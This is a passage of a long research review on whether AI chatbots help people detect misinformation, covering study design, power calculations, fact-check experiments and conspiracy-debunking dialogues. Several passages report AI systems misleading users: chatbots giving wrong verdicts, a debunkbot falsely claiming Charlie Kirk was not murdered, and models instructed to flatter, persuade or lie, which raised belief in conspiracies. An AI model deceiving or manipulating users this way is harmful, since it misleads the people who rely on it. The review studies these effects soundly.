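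The best protection against bias from dropout is to lose few participants. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending one session and $50 for attending both, and 97% came back. When more people drop out, researchers should report how many left each group and compare the pre-test scores of those who left with those of the people who stayed.

### How small an effect can a study detect?

A well-designed study could still be too small to give a useful answer if, for example, it had 67 people in each group, each person judged four headlines as real or fake per session, and average accuracy was about 70%. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long study that analysed 67 people, all in one group, with four new items in each unaided test.

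The uncertainty follows from a short calculation, which treats all the judgements as independent:

1. One yes-or-no judgement with a 70% chance of being correct has a variance of 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21.
2. Each group makes 67 × 4 = 268 judgements in a session. The standard error of its average score, meaning the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(0.21 ÷ 268), or 2.8 percentage points.
3. A difference-in-differences combines four such averages, one for each group at each test. Their variances add up, so the standard error doubles to 5.6 points.

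By convention, a study can reliably detect an effect if it has an 80% chance of producing a statistically significant result. That requires a true effect about 2.8 times the standard error, which here is nearly 16 points. Accuracy would have to fall from 70% to 54%, for example, which is not far above guessing. With the same standard error, the estimated 2-point decline in the invented example has a 95% confidence interval from a 13-point decline to a 9-point gain. A study of this size could easily miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference would be weak evidence that the chatbot had no effect.

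More people or more items would help:

| People per group | Items per session | Standard error | Reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4 | 5.6 points | 16 points |
| 67 | 8 | 4.0 points | 11 points |
| 67 | 16 | 2.8 points | 8 points |
| 268 | 4 | 2.8 points | 8 points |
| 268 | 16 | 1.4 points | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 16 | 0.7 points | 2 points |

Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many judgements. On these figures, it makes no difference whether they come from more people or more items, and extra items are usually much cheaper. In practice, adding items has limits. Sixteen headlines before a conversation and sixteen after it already come to 32 judgements per person, enough for fatigue to become a concern.

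The assumption of independence also makes long tests look more precise than they are. Some people will improve over a month and others will get worse, and asking each of them more questions doesn't average out those differences. If people's true changes varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, testing 67 people on 16 items each would give a standard error of 3.8 points, instead of the 2.8 calculated by assuming independence. Testing 268 people on four items each would produce the same number of answers with a standard error of 3.1, so it would be better to add people than to give each person more items.

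A large sample of people also can't make up for a narrow choice of headlines. If a thousand people judged the same four headlines, the result would be precise for those four, but it could differ for another four if the chatbot's advice helps with some fakes and misleads people about others. It is better to draw each person's headlines at random from a large pool.

### Fading or harm?

Even a study with a control group can make a harmless chatbot look harmful if it takes the baseline just after the conversation. Suppose the conversation raises accuracy for a day and the gain then disappears. The chatbot group starts high and returns to its usual level, so the difference-in-differences is negative even though the chatbot left nobody less accurate than before.

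Two invented chatbots show the difference:

| | Before the conversation | Just after | A week later | Change from "just after", relative to control | Change from "before", relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-AI control | 70% | 70% | 70% | | |
| Chatbot whose benefit fades | 70% | 76% | 70% | −6 points | 0 |
| Chatbot that does harm | 70% | 76% | 64% | −12 points | −6 points |

Both chatbots appear to cause a decline if a study measures change from just after the conversation, but only the second does if the study measures from before it. People who used the first chatbot have returned to the control group's level, while people who used the second have fallen below it and would have been better off without the conversation.

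When a study has only the later baseline, readers can often work out the answer by adding the initial gain to the later relative change. The sum is +6 − 6 = 0 for the first chatbot and +6 − 12 = −6 for the second. If the researchers assigned people at random and kept nearly all of them in the study, readers can also just compare the two groups on the final test.

Contractor and Reyes's results show how misleading it can be to use the immediate test as the baseline. Their AI group scored 7.2 points higher than the controls on that test and 3.9 points higher a week later. From that baseline, the AI group lost about 3 points more than the controls, a difference that chance could explain. But at the end of the week, its students still appeared to know more than the controls, who had never been allowed AI, though this lead fell slightly short of conventional statistical significance.

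Both main studies of chatbots and misinformation need this check. Jaidka and colleagues measured change over a week from scores taken after the conversation, and the largest decline that Rani and colleagues report is measured from a test taken after the first chatbot session.

To show harm, a study must find that the chatbot group ends up below the control group by more than chance would explain, not just that an earlier benefit has disappeared. If chance could explain the difference, the confidence interval shows how much harm or benefit is still possible, which can be a lot in a small study.

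### What each design can answer

| Design | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted phase only | How accurate are people with the chatbot? | How well they would do alone |
| Unaided pre-test, then assisted phase on the same items | How much do their verdicts change during the conversation? | Whether a second look alone would have changed them |
| The same, with a no-AI control that judges the items twice | How large is the assistance effect? | Whether anyone learned |
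| Repeated unaided tests on unseen items, one group | Does unaided accuracy change while people are using a chatbot? | Whether the chatbot caused the change |
| Unaided pre-test and same-day test on unseen items, with a no-AI control | Does the chatbot produce a same-day skill? | Whether the skill lasts |
| The same, with a delayed test | Does the skill last, fade or turn into harm? | Whether the immediate test helped to preserve it |
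| The same, with some people randomly skipping the immediate test | Does the skill last without a test to reinforce it? | Whether conversation was necessary |
| The same, with an active control that reads the same facts | Does conversation teach more than text? | Which part of the conversation matters |

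## How much do assistants improve judgement while people are using them?

A chatbot improves people's judgement when it corrects answers they would have got wrong, and harms it when it talks them out of answers they would have got right. The assistance effect is the difference between the two:

gain = share of judgements wrong and then corrected − share of judgements right and then spoiled

Suppose the woman who asked about the flooded airport judges 100 headlines as real or fake and would get 80 right alone. A chatbot that judges 95% of headlines correctly, whether or not she finds them hard, contradicts 19 of her 20 mistakes and 4 of her 80 correct answers. If she always accepts its answer, she finishes with 95 right. A chatbot that judges only 75% correctly contradicts 15 of her mistakes and 20 of her correct answers, so she finishes with 75 right if she always accepts its answer.

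| Chatbot's accuracy | How often she accepts its verdict when they disagree | Corrected | Spoiled | Her assisted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Always | 19 | 4 | 95% |
| 95% | Half the time | 9.5 | 2 | 87.5% |
| 75% | Always | 15 | 20 | 75% |
| 75% | Half the time | 7.5 | 10 | 77.5% |

Her *deference*, meaning how often she gives up her own answer when the chatbot disagrees, is an asset with the better chatbot and a cost with the worse one. If she defers equally often whether the chatbot is right or wrong, the sum reduces to:

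gain = deference × (chatbot's accuracy − her unaided accuracy)

This holds even if she and the chatbot tend to misjudge the same headlines, because headlines they agree on don't change her score. Someone who defers in this way benefits only if the chatbot is more accurate than she is. A more selective user can do better. If she accepted 80% of the weaker chatbot's good corrections but only 30% of its bad ones, she would gain 12 correct answers, lose 6 and finish with 86.

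### The first experiments with ChatGPT

In an early experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether 20 claims each were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia pages, aiming to fool readers, and half the claims were true. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. A third saw a short explanation that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had written from those paragraphs. The explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

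| People's accuracy | Claims alone | With Wikipedia passages | With ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 59% | 73% | 74% |
| Claims ChatGPT got right | 61% | 79% | 87% |
| Claims ChatGPT got wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% |

The explanations helped about as much as the passages, and people needed only 1.0 minute per claim instead of 2.5. But when an explanation was wrong, people judged fewer than half of the claims correctly. Weighted by how often each case arose, right explanations added about 20 points to overall accuracy and wrong ones removed about 3. Si and colleagues say people over-relied on the explanations, but people didn't follow them blindly. Right explanations eliminated about two-thirds of the mistakes people made alone, while wrong ones turned just under a third of their correct answers into mistakes. All of these figures are rough because each group had 16 people.

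Compared with the passages, explanations helped by 8 points when they were right and hurt by 19 points when they were wrong, so they are better overall only if they are right more than about 70% of the time. At 78%, their advantage is small. These figures suggest that if a model were right 95% of the time and people relied on it to the same degree, its explanations would beat the passages by nearly 7 points.

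Si and colleagues also tried to make people more critical. Showing them a ChatGPT argument for each side reduced their reliance on wrong explanations, as did showing the passages next to the explanation. Neither method made people more accurate than showing the passages alone.

A larger experiment on news had a worse result. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024), a representative sample of 2,159 Americans saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), some saw fact-checks by people, and some saw none. Among those asked whether they believed the headlines, human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a 10-point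 fall to a 1-point gain).

DeVerna and colleagues report that ChatGPT correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 of the true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13, often because it had no information on whether the event had happened. Belief in the 4 mislabelled headlines fell by about 13 points, and belief in the 2 false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about rose by 9 points. Those 6 headlines account for roughly 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost.

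ChatGPT's 18 correct warnings seem to have had very little effect. People may already have had little belief in the false headlines, since human fact-checks barely changed it either and worked instead by persuading people to believe true headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data, counts "unsure" as a wrong answer and so puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, about the same as guessing. Deferring to an assistant with that accuracy could hardly have helped anyone.

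### Newer assistants and search engines

Many current assistants can look up events missing from GPT-3.5's training data, and this seems to have helped. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports an experiment with a live chatbot that could search the web and was instructed to check facts. It helped people tell true headlines from false ones, which ChatGPT had not done in the earlier experiment. The paper suggests three reasons: the chatbot's set-up, the use of headlines from the previous six months, and the freedom to converse instead of reading a screenshot. All three changed together, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. Wrong verdicts still shifted people's beliefs significantly, as they had in the earlier experiment.

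Several studies compare chatbots with search engines, since people can also check a doubtful claim by searching for it. In *CANDY* (2025), a Chinese study with 140 questions, people who used GPT-4o with web retrieval scored between 77% and 88%, depending on their level of education. People who used the search engine Baidu scored between 69% and 86%. GPT-4o's advantage ranged from 2 to 12 points across the education groups.

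A British trial found that chatbots had almost no advantage over search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,147 people to research political topics with one or the other. Both groups came to agree more with true statements and less with false ones. Research had an estimated effect of 0.26 on the trial's statistical scale, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13.

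The trial makes a large difference between the two methods unlikely, but a modest one in either direction is still possible. Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that the methods work equally well is therefore a little too strong, because the interval extends well beyond the ±0.05 range they had decided in advance to treat as negligible. The chatbot group took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the other group.

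*The News with ChatGPT* describes an experiment in which 921 people in the United States and India received political news in one of four formats. Those who received GPT-4o's results reported learning more but were worse at discerning misinformation, particularly if they used a conversational chatbot. Women and non-binary participants gained more knowledge than men, but their discernment also fell more.

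The quality of the articles may partly explain this result. An accompanying audit of 592,008 articles found that GPT-4o's news search returned less relevant and more controversial material than Google News. The chatbot also served as a tutor rather than a fact-checker. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, a later version of the study, Jaidka and Furniturewala explain that it tutored people on questions about political news, using articles the researchers supplied, and was not supposed to answer the questions directly. About 95% of the Indian participants had a master's degree or a doctorate, so they were far from typical. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when someone asks a chatbot to check a doubtful headline.

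### Why people accept wrong answers

A conversational style may make a false answer more believable. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try an AI assistant that gave them misinformation. The assistant supposedly specialised in health, and one of its false answers was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the assistant more when its style was more conversational.

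Some participants also saw a small warning icon, a button they could press to check the evidence for the answer, or one they had to press before continuing. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half did so when it was optional. Because the assistant gave only false information, the experiment can't show whether checking made people more discerning or just more suspicious of the assistant.

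People also often failed to check a chatbot's answers in an experiment that mixed right and wrong ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions on obscure facts, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly, arranged at random. Participants could consult any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

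People still accepted wrong answers, especially from a chatbot with a warm style. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, rather than on the answer itself. Some always checked and others never did, and neither habit distinguishes good corrections from bad ones. Consulting a second AI tool was associated with higher accuracy, but using ordinary web search was not. Participants chose how to check, so the second tool may not have caused the difference.

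Better explanations may help people notice bad advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that identified the relevant evidence and how it supported the verdict did not lead people to accept more wrong advice than they did with no explanation. People may notice inconsistencies more easily when they can see the evidence. However, the paper warns that an explanation built on cherry-picked evidence could be highly persuasive.

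People also respond to a verdict given without any conversation. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (Hoq, Facciani and Weninger, 2025), 1,000 people rated the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw each headline with a ChatGPT label ranging from "inaccurate" to "accurate", and their ratings closely followed the labels. Political bias labels from the company Ground News persuaded people less consistently across the political spectrum.

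Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, compare 244 people who saw AI credibility labels with 278 who saw none, mainly to find out whether language models can stand in for human participants. On average, the labels raised people's ratings slightly, accounting for about 0.3% of the variation. Much of the labels' influence cancels out in this average, because some push ratings up and others push them down. These analyses do not measure whether people became better at telling true headlines from false ones, so they are evidence of deference to the labels, not of better judgement.

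### How often are current assistants right about false claims?

In July 2026, NPR tested six popular chatbots with web access and found that they debunked false stories roughly three-quarters of the time (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). NPR ran the test with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, which supplied 15 stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The testers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?").

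An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, failed to debunk a story about thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

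NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, this time counting an answer as a failure only if it didn't challenge the story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant result on its first page repeated the falsehood. This standard is generous to search engines, because a reader might well click on a bad link even when the page included a good one. Chatbots still failed less often. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than the ordinary links, although Google's summaries did much better than Bing's.

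Google objected that questions like these are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The choice of questions does make a large difference, as other tests show:

- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a test by the company Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions on a wide range of news topics to four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. This is a stricter measure than NPR's, because an answer can get a detail wrong and still reach the right verdict.
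- Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) covers a NewsGuard test of seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China. They failed to debunk the claims 53% of the time.
- Language may matter too. When the NPR testers asked in English about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked about the petition in Mandarin, DeepSeek repeated the false claim and cited a Russian state outlet.

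These tests do not clearly show whether assistants are improving. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* describes earlier NewsGuard audits in which chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so some of the increase came from chatbots attempting questions they would previously have refused. The 2026 test used different questions and a different definition of failure, so its results are not directly comparable with those of the earlier audits.

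### When is the help large, small or negative?

A debunking rate of 75% doesn't show that current assistants would make a good judge of news worse, even though it matches the accuracy of the weaker chatbot in the invented example. The propaganda stories were recent and often obscure, and people might score much lower than 75% on them without help. The NPR test also included only false stories, so it doesn't measure how often assistants wrongly reject true news.

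That missing figure could matter more than the published one. Suppose 5% of the headlines someone sees are fake. A chatbot that catches 75% of fakes and confirms 98% of true stories would be right about 97% of those headlines. One that catches 95% of fakes but confirms only 80% of true stories would be right about 81%. The second would score better on a test like NPR's, but it would far more often mislead a user who defers to it. The two would be about equally accurate if half the headlines the user asked about were fake, which is possible if she asks only about those she already doubts.

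Assistants tend to help most when people do badly alone and the assistant has good evidence to draw on. Unaided readers were right about Si and colleagues' difficult claims only 59% of the time, which left plenty of room for improvement. The average gain during conversations was even larger, at 21 points, in the month-long study by Rani and colleagues. Assistants help less when people already judge well or could find the same evidence by searching. Sometimes the reason for a small benefit is harder to identify. In the three-country experiment by Jaidka and colleagues, the chatbot immediately improved discernment by only 0.097 standard deviations.

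Assistants are most likely to do harm when good sources are scarce, as with breaking news. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. True reports that no other outlet has confirmed are a particular risk, since the assistant may lead a user to doubt a report she had correctly believed.

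An assistant can also mislead people because someone has told it to, although the instruction doesn't always work. In a second trial by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, GPT-4o instructed to flatter or persuade users had about the same effect on beliefs as the ordinary version. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, allowed models to lie. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, models that argued for a conspiracy theory substantially increased belief in it, and people rated them as more informative than models that argued against it.

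## When a chatbot corrects a false belief, does the correction last?

The strongest evidence that a chatbot's correction can last comes from research on conspiracy theories, which explain important events as secret plots by powerful people. These theories are a demanding test because many psychologists have thought that believing in them meets emotional needs and therefore resists evidence.

### An experiment with 2,190 believers

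*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. The researchers suspected that earlier corrections had failed because they were too general. Two people can believe that the government killed John F. Kennedy for quite different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may answer neither of them. A language model can answer each person's own reasons, so the experiments worked like this:

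1. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing, then explained what evidence had persuaded them.
2. The model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the analysis left out anyone who gave a rating below 50.
3. The software passed the theory, the rating and the participant's reasons to the model, with the reasons as the opening message of the conversation. The instructions told the model to persuade the participant to stop believing the theory, using simple language.
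4. The participant and the model exchanged three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.
5. Participants rated the same sentence again.

A randomly assigned control group had a three-round conversation about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether cats or dogs are better.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, which had about twice as many people, the difference was 12.3 points. The paper's summary figure, a reduction of about 20%, is the fall in the average rating relative to its starting value (for example, from 84 to 66), not the share of people who abandoned their theory. Most people became less sure of their theory but still leaned towards believing it. In the first experiment, 27% of the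 treated group ended below 50, compared with 2% of the control group.

Costello and colleagues contacted participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and two months. Belief in the treated group had hardly changed since the end of the conversation. By the two-month survey, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a 95% interval of about 2.3 points either way. Nearly a third of participants had dropped out by then, at almost the same rate in both groups. If everyone who dropped out had returned to their original beliefs, an effect of about 11 points would remain (16.8 × 0.68), so dropout alone can't explain the result.

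The effect was smaller, about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world. The corrections seem to have been accurate. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims the model made in a sample of conversations, judging 127 true and one misleading.

### What made people change their minds?

Costello and colleagues later tried to find out which parts of the conversation mattered. In the first of the two experiments in *Just the Facts*, they gave 1,290 believers different versions of it:

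| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Standard: the AI argues against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 points |
| Participants know in advance that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Participants think of the conversation as a debate | 11.9 points |
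| The AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without facts or reasoning was clearly weaker than the standard one. Costello and colleagues called that result a null effect in a 2025 version of the paper, which is why some accounts say the effect vanished. The current figure of 3.8 points is significantly above zero, but this experiment had no untreated control group. In the second experiment, people who talked about something irrelevant lowered their ratings by 1.4 points, so persuasion without facts may have lowered them by only 2 or 3 points.

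When the facts were removed, the model told far more stories and spoke more about the harm that conspiracy theories do. The experiment therefore shows that evidence works better than stories and appeals to empathy, but it doesn't show that evidence is the only ingredient. It could also reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, more than half of the standard effect, so some of the other features may matter modestly.

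The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and compared a full conversation with a single tailored message. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation and by 11.8 points after the message. Once the fall in the control group is subtracted, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a 95% interval from 58% to 101%.

It seems to matter little whether people think the evidence comes from a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. All 955 were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. The label made no significant difference to either. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected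 an AI, while 45% wrote comments that clearly treated their partner as human. Leaving out the suspicious participants didn't change the result.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reaches a slightly different conclusion, that chatbots are less effective when people perceive them as AI. Both papers conclude that the effect does not come from this perception. Trust in AI seems to help somewhat. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments, the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust, though even people with fairly low trust changed their ratings by nearly 11 points.

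Neither *Just the Facts* nor the experiment by Boissin and colleagues retested people later, so they help explain why belief falls but not why it stays lower.

### Antisemitism, breaking news and textbook myths

Other experiments have used the same method on beliefs that might be harder to change. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) studied 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 13.1 points more among those who discussed their theory with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet than among those who discussed working from home. A third group also discussed working from home, then read a message calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 9.3 points more after the debunking conversation than after this bare warning, which suggests that people weren't simply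 lowering their ratings to please the researchers.

A chatbot has less evidence to draw on when a conspiracy theory concerns a recent event. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested their "debunkbot" within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Compared with an irrelevant conversation, it reduced belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points respectively, roughly half the effect for older theories. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and more on urging caution, asking reflective questions and recommending credible sources.

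In 34 conversations, the debunkbot wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered, probably because its training ended before his death. The researchers kept these conversations in their analysis, and leaving them out made little difference to the immediate results.

Corbett and Tangen (2025), in *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, turned to ordinary misconceptions about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. They asked 375 people to rate 16 misconceptions and worked on the one that each person believed most strongly. One group discussed it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another read a textbook-style passage of similar length about it, and a third chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. The table shows average belief among people who completed every survey:

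| | Before | Just after | 10 days later | 2 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue about the misconception | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

The AI dialogue reduced belief more than the passage did, and both reduced it far more than the unrelated chat. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the dialogue's advantage over the passage had diminished by two months, because it was no longer statistically significant. Their estimates only weakly support this. After adjustment for starting beliefs, the advantage was 9.8 points immediately, 12.2 points at 10 days and 8.1 points at two months. The 95% interval for the two-month estimate runs from a 1-point disadvantage to a 17-point advantage, so the dialogue could have kept its full lead or lost it.

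The passages may also have been a fairly weak comparison condition, because they addressed each misconception only indirectly, by explaining the science accurately. A standard refutation text includes the myth and an explicit statement that it is wrong.

### How much of the correction remains?

How much of the correction lasts depends heavily on the comparison. People who discussed their misconception with the AI rated their belief in it 39 points lower just after the conversation and 34 points lower two months later, so they kept nearly 90% of the change. But the AI's adjusted advantage over the unrelated chat fell from 37 points to 20, so only a little over half of that advantage remained.

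Most of that shrinkage came from the control group, whose belief fell from 85 to 75 without any correction. Regression to the mean is a likely reason, because Corbett and Tangen chose the claim each person had rated highest out of 16. Some people may also have looked up the claim after the survey.

The study of antisemitic theories shows the same pattern. Average belief in the debunking group fell from 82 to 67 during the experiment and was 70 about five weeks later, so 80% of the fall remained. Rabb and colleagues also used a regression to estimate how much of each person's immediate change remained, and got 49%. They attribute the apparent decay mainly to belief declining in the control group.

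Comparing the treated group with a control group better measures what the chatbot contributed. The original conspiracy experiment's finding of almost no decay comes from comparing the treated group with its own earlier ratings. The correction clearly lasted, but "undiminished" may overstate the chatbot's effect.

### How long do ordinary fact-checks last?

Research on whether the effects of ordinary fact-checks last has produced conflicting results. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) found that the effects were still detectable about two weeks later in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (Carey and colleagues, 2022), which covered Britain, Canada and the United States, found that they disappeared within weeks.

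The comparison between two months and two weeks is uneven because the conspiracy experiments selected people who already believed a claim and gave each of them several minutes of rebuttal. A short fact-check has less time to persuade, and many of its readers may never have believed the claim, so there is less belief to reduce. A small effect also becomes undetectable sooner than a large one, even if both fade at the same rate.

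The textbook group in Corbett and Tangen's experiment makes a fairer comparison, because its members were the same kind of people and spent a similar amount of time. After two months, their belief in their misconception was still 12 points lower than the control group's. A correction delivered without conversation can therefore last at least two months.

Static text doesn't always work so well. In the experiments on breaking news, another group read a list of 15 fact-checked points about the event, with sources. The debunkbot beat this list by 5.6 points in the Trump experiment and 6.5 in the Kirk experiment. It beat an irrelevant conversation by only slightly more, so the list must have had little effect. The textbook passage may have worked better because it addressed the reader's particular misconception, while the list covered the event in general and could easily have missed the reader's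 reasons for suspicion. That would also fit the success of the single tailored message in *Just the Facts*. A chatbot's main advantage may be that it can write a relevant rebuttal for anyone, on almost any subject, in seconds.

### Is spillover a sign of skill?

A lasting correction doesn't show that people have gained a lasting skill, but one result from the first conspiracy experiment suggests that the effect extended beyond the theory discussed. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA staged the moon landings. Costello and colleagues left out any that matched the theory under discussion. Average belief in the others fell by 3.1 points in the treated group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. After two months, the treated group was still 2.5 points below its starting level.

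This *spillover* could mean that people had learned to weigh evidence better, or that they had become more doubtful of anything that sounds like a conspiracy theory. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know whether belief in conspiracies that really took place also fell.

The survey included three true conspiracies: the CIA's MK Ultra mind-control experiments, the Pentagon's Operation Northwoods proposal for staged terrorist attacks, and the tobacco industry's concealment of the dangers of smoking. The gap between ratings of true and false conspiracies widened by 1.5 points more in the treated group than in the control group (95% interval −0.04 to 2.95), just short of statistical significance. Belief in the false theories fell by 4.7 points relative to the control group. Together, these figures imply that belief in the true conspiracies also fell, by about 3 points.

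That estimate is rough because the figures come from slightly different analyses and there were only three true items. If it is about right, roughly two-thirds of the spillover was general doubt (in signal detection terms, a shift in people's cut-off), and at most a third was better discernment. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may have overlooked the true items among so many false ones and so rated them all alike.

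Some of the falls in belief may not have been improvements. One of the 15 statements treated as false was that special interest groups suppress, or have suppressed in the past, technologies for cheaper or cleaner energy. Rabb and colleagues classified the same statement as true in their survey, so someone who came to doubt it would be counted as better informed in one study and worse informed in the other.

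The misconception experiment also suggests that participants did not learn a general skill for judging evidence. Such a skill should have helped them with the 15 misconceptions they had not discussed, but belief in those fell by about 2 points in all three groups, and the groups did not differ significantly at any later stage. Corbett and Tangen suggest that doubting one conspiracy theory weakens belief in others because the theories support one another, whereas myths about psychology are isolated errors. This is plausible, and it implies that whether correcting one belief weakens others depends on how the beliefs are connected.

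Two follow-ups to the breaking-news experiments came closer to testing people on something new, because they asked about events that happened after the conversation. In one, police had charged a second man with trying to kill Trump two months after the first attempt on his life. Among 270 returning participants, those who had talked to the debunkbot had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt.

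The Kirk experiment did not repeat this success. About a month later, Costello and colleagues asked 872 returning participants about a deadly attack on a Mormon church in Michigan. The debunkbot group scored only 0.5 points lower on conspiracy beliefs about the attack, a difference that chance could easily explain. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but after adjustment for who had returned, the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant. The debunkbot had urged caution more often in the Trump conversations. Such advice might carry over better than facts about one gunman, but this is a guess based on only two events.

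Even a clear success would not have shown whether people had become better at detecting misinformation, because the surveys measured only how strongly they believed in a plot or a cover-up. Someone who had learned to weigh evidence would have given much the same answers as someone who had decided to trust official accounts. None of these experiments tested whether people could sort a balanced set of new true and false claims. Rani and colleagues, who borrowed the method for their month-long study, noted that the gains could come from reliance on the chatbot or from skills people had learned, and they tested participants on new items without the chatbot.

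## What happened to unaided judgement over a month of chatbot use?

Before the month-long study, the same team ran a single-session pilot, reported in *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025). Eighty people judged four news items, each a headline with an image, then discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. Accuracy rose from about 60% to about 90%, but was back at about 60% on four new items that people judged alone straight afterwards. To make the task hard, the team used real stories that sound unlikely, such as one about Donald Trump at McDonald's, and invented ones that sound credible.

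A single session may have been too short to teach people much. The researchers thought longer exposure might produce learning and said they wanted to test people again after a week and a month. Their larger study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, repeated the whole procedure three times over four weeks.

### How the study worked

The team recruited 105 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67 for the analysis. They took part in weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each 40-minute session had the same steps:

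1. Participants judged four headline-image pairs alone, two real and two fake. They answered "real" or "fake" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
2. They discussed each pair with the chatbot for up to nine rounds.
3. They judged the same four pairs again.
4. They judged four unseen pairs alone.

In weeks 2 and 4, the last step also included two items from the previous session to test retention. The paper doesn't report a separate score for these items, so it doesn't show whether the corrections lasted.

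The items came from MiRAGeNews, which contains real news photographs with captions and AI-generated image-caption pairs. Someone could therefore do well by recognising generated images or odd captions. The study did not test out-of-context images like the airport photograph.

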